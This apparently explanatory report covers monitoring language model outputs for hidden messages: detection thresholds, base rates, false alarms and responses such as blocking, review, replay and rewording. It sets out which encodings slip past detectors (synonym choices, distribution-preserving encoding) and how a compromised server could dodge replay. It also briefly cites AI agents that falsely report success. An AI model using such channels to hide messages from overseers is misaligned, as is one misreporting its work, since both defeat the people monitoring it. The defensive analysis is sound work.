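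Detecting a small gap also takes many questions. The gap combines four measured accuracies, and if each is near 50 percent and comes from n separate questions, its standard error is about 1/√n. With 1,000 questions, that is 3.2 percentage points, so a real gap of 2 points could not be distinguished from sampling noise. Reducing the error to half a point would take 40,000 questions. An operator can run a test that large when inspecting a model before release, but not for every reply.

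## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens after a flag

An operator using a detector has to choose the score at which to flag a text and decide what to do with flagged texts. A detector that performs well overall can provide almost no protection if the threshold is too strict, and a looser threshold can produce more false alarms than the operator can handle.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one text in 10,000 carries a hidden message, and a detector catches half of those texts and wrongly flags 0.96 percent of clean ones. In a million texts, 100 carry messages, and the detector catches 50 of them. It also flags about 9,600 clean texts, so only about 0.5 percent of the texts it flags carry a message.

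In general, let p be the share of texts with messages (the base rate), d the share of those texts that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When messages are rare, the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Even if the detector in the example caught every message, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it caught half of the messages, it would need a false positive rate of one in 20,000.

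Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In one example, a small network records 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. If the software catches both and raises one false alarm a day, two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it raises 100 false alarms a day, or one per 1,000 events, only 2 percent are right. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in a warning system by the time half its alarms are false.

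Provos and Honeyman (2001) ran into the same problem in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*. They scanned two million images from eBay auctions after press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in online images. Their program flagged about 17,000. It had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photos from a digital camera, but many internet images were of much lower quality. The researchers then used 60 computers to guess passwords for 15,000 of the flagged images. They recovered the test messages they had planted and found no others.

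### Detection rates for three kinds of message

The rates of 50 and 0.96 percent in the first example come from *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a November 2026 study by Dimgba and Williams. Two 7-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, wrote 160 replies of about 64 or 256 tokens. For each reply, the researchers tried to make three versions that contained a hidden message. One version encoded bits in the choice among the eight most probable tokens, one in the choice of synonyms, and one in invisible Unicode characters. All three methods worked for 104 replies, which gave 104 clean texts and 312 with messages.

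The detector combines 17 measurements. Ten are based on token probabilities, five from each of two smaller language models, and include perplexity and the share of unusually improbable tokens. Another five compare the two models' scores. The last two estimate whether the reply answers the prompt and how close it is in meaning to a paraphrase. A formula like the one in a linear probe turns the measurements into a single score. Dimgba and Williams trained the detector on nine topics and tested it on the tenth, holding out each topic in turn. A separate scanner flags suspicious invisible characters.

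The researchers measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used for probes. The curve plots the share of hidden messages caught against the share of clean texts flagged at every possible threshold. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers set the strict threshold in the table to flag about 1 percent of clean texts.

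| Text | Hidden bits per reply | AUROC | Flagged at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rank | One per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible Unicode | 8 | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean | None | – | 1 of 104 |

The overall AUROC of 0.904 is the average of the three results, and it would fall to 0.725 if every sender used synonyms. At the strict threshold, the detector flagged synonym messages and clean texts at the same rate, so a flag would not be evidence of a synonym message.

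A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. The AUROC for token-rank messages was 0.986, but about half of them went undetected at such a threshold. A few clean replies with unusually high scores can force a strict threshold up, yet they barely affect AUROC because it averages over all thresholds.

### Rewriting everything or only flagged text

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a small model, Gemma 2 2B, reworded texts that the detector flagged, and a cleaning program stripped invisible characters. The researchers then checked whether the receiver could still recover the whole message. They compared the results with those from changing every text and from using a looser threshold chosen for the best F1 score.

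| Result, out of 104 | Change every text | Looser threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Unicode messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean replies changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewording stopped 99 percent of synonym messages when applied to all of them, but the detector with the strict threshold sent only one of the 104 to be reworded. A better rewriting program would not have helped, because the other 103 messages never reached it. With the looser threshold, rewording stopped 72 messages but also changed a third of the clean replies.

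Using F1 probably lowered this threshold. Three-quarters of the test texts had hidden messages, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.857, not far below the detector's 0.893. In traffic with one hidden message per 10,000 texts, flagging everything would give an F1 of almost zero.

Averages can make the harm to clean replies look smaller than it is. In a test with 48 clean replies, the system reworded 16. Similarity in meaning to the originals averaged 0.987 across all 48, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the 32 unchanged replies raised that average. The reworded ones averaged 0.96, and the worst scored 0.92. The same small model did the rewording and measured the similarity. A similarity score also can't establish that every fact is still correct or that program code still runs.

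In the same 48-reply test, more bits were recovered when the sender could change channel, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to other systems. The models were small, the synonym messages had at most four bits, and some token-rank texts contained visible oddities such as "schedulING". The probability measurements could not detect a sender who used distribution-preserving encoding. The rewording test also counted only complete recovery, so part of a message might have survived. For token-rank messages, though, the bits the receiver still got were correct 49.6 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

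### Choosing a threshold

One way to set a threshold is to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed message. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for errors in a program that drafts replies to customers, assuming that each false alarm costs $0.42 in staff time and each missed error costs $50. The cheapest setting depended on how common errors were. A single detector was cheapest when 2 percent of drafts had errors, but at 20 percent, adding a second detector lowered the total cost despite causing more false alarms.

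At those prices, reviewing the alarms in the first example would lose money. The detector raises about 192 false alarms for each message it catches, so the review would cost $81 per caught message and save $50. The same review would be well worth the money if the message could contain a key worth a million dollars.

An operator who can't quantify the harm of a missed message can instead set an acceptable false positive rate and choose the detector that catches the most messages at that rate. Levecque, Klein and colleagues take this approach to hidden messages in images in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*. They object that the usual error score treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. In their tests, the final detector kept false positives to the chosen rate, even when that rate was below one in 10,000. But at such low rates it caught far fewer messages than an existing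 detector that doesn't control its false positive rate.

Confirming a low false positive rate takes a lot of clean text. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 20,000, an operator needs about 60,000 clean texts with no false alarms. The strict threshold in *STEGOGUARD-LM* produced one false alarm in 104 replies, so its true rate could be as high as about 5 percent. *SITO* (2026) reports a similar limit in its test of a commercial filter for harmful text. In three categories the filter flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English examples, but the data could not rule out a false positive rate of 3.2 percent. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct even if 1 percent of all texts were harmful.

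The clean texts must also resemble the operator's own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of harmless prompts from another collection. An operator with only enough staff to review the false alarms expected at 1 percent would get two to nearly four times that many.

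### Blocking, cleaning, review and replay

A service that sends a million replies a day would have about 9,600 false alarms daily at a false positive rate of 0.96 percent. The table shows the effects of these false alarms under four ways of handling a flag, assuming that each review takes one minute.

| Response | What happens to a flagged reply | Daily cost of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed refusal replaces it | 9,600 requests without an answer |
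| Clean | A program rewords it or strips characters | 9,600 altered answers |
| Review | A person reads it before release | 160 hours of work |
| Replay | A trusted machine recomputes it | 0.2 to 0.3 percent more computing |

At the looser threshold, which changed 35 of 104 clean replies, review would take about 5,600 hours a day.

Blocking an answer stops the whole hidden message, however it was encoded. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a common design, in which a second model labels each answer safe or unsafe and a standard refusal replaces the unsafe ones. The second model must process every answer, which can be too much for a phone or other small device. Blocking also shows an accomplice which replies the detector caught, and as with rejected records, the pattern of refusals can carry a message.

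Having a person review flagged answers avoids refusing harmless ones but delays them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) already tells government agencies to quarantine manually exported data that fails a security check until someone has reviewed it. A reviewer can recognize a misplaced calculation or a message spelled out in first letters, but usually can't tell from a fluent paragraph alone whether its word choices encode anything. Provos and Honeyman could test their suspicions only because the programs they targeted stored recognizable data with each message.

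An operator with limited staff can review only the texts with the highest scores. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this kind of review on AI agents that wrongly report success. Reviewing the 10 percent of runs with the highest scores caught 72 percent of the false reports, but half of the reviewed runs were false alarms. This implies that about 7 percent of all runs contained a false report. If one text in 10,000 contained a hidden message, hidden messages would be about 700 times rarer than those false reports, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on clean texts.

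Replay suits a second check because it takes little compute and is much more reliable than judging the text. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* also proposes two complementary tests for images, one designed for few false alarms and the other for few misses. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, the attacker either intercepts the model's answer or controls the choice of tokens, and replay can expose both attacks if the log is trustworthy. Replay can't clear a text when the suspected sender is the model itself. The operator should also keep replaying random unflagged replies on the trusted machine, because otherwise a compromised server could avoid replay by evading the detector.

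Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes a detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Suppose one account in 10,000 hides a message in every reply, and the detector has the rates from the first example. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the account is hiding messages by 50/0.96, or about 52. The probability that it is hiding messages is 0.5 percent after one flag, 21 percent if its first two replies are both flagged, and 93 percent if its first three all are.

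This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. But a customer who often asks for poetry or unusual technical text might trigger one after another, so an operator needs a test calibrated on whole accounts, like the sequential alarm for replay. Waiting for a second flag also fails against a short leak, since an encryption key could be sent out before then.

### When to change every text

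Network engineers faced the same choice between acting on alarms and changing all traffic. The active warden that Fisk and colleagues built runs in real time, with no person deciding which packets to clean. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed such wardens, warned that reacting after the fact may be too late to prevent substantial damage. Detection before cleaning is still common, but it has proved unreliable for messages hidden in the size and timing of packets. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors do not work reliably across different applications, and that some raise many false alarms.

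The numbers from *STEGOGUARD-LM* allow a rough comparison for text. Changing every reply instead of using the strict threshold would stop 102 more of the 104 synonym messages, but it would alter the 99 percent of clean replies that the strict threshold leaves alone. At one message per 10,000 replies, this is worthwhile if letting one message through does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as altering one clean reply. For token-rank messages, it would have to do about 19,000 times as much harm, because the detector already catches half of them.

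Altering a clean reply does almost no harm when the change doesn't affect its meaning. An operator should therefore make such changes to every output, not just flagged ones, because a detector could miss some hidden messages. These changes include sorting the fields of JSON records, converting outputs to text and back to tokens, and stripping invisible characters from replies on a service that writes only plain English.

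Rewording every reply is harder to justify, because it could introduce an error into a contract, a medical answer or a program. Blocking a four-bit message hidden in synonym choices is seldom worth that risk. But 64 such messages could carry a 256-bit key, and nearly all of them would go undetected at the strict threshold. An operator protecting a valuable secret might reword every casual reply, where small changes do little harm, and use replay or a strict format for the rest.

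Light changes to a text may be enough to disrupt some hidden channels. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) studied channels that no secret key protects, such as those that two parties use to agree on a key. They found that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If 100 errors were enough in 10,000 words, about 200 would be enough in 40,000. A warden could therefore disrupt these channels by making occasional changes to all traffic, and the share of text that needed changing would shrink as an exchange grew longer. The law doesn't cover parties who already share a key.

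An operator who changes every text can still run a detector on the originals and log its alarms. The detector can then use a looser threshold, because a false alarm no longer affects the customer. Repeated alarms on one server or account can prompt an investigation.
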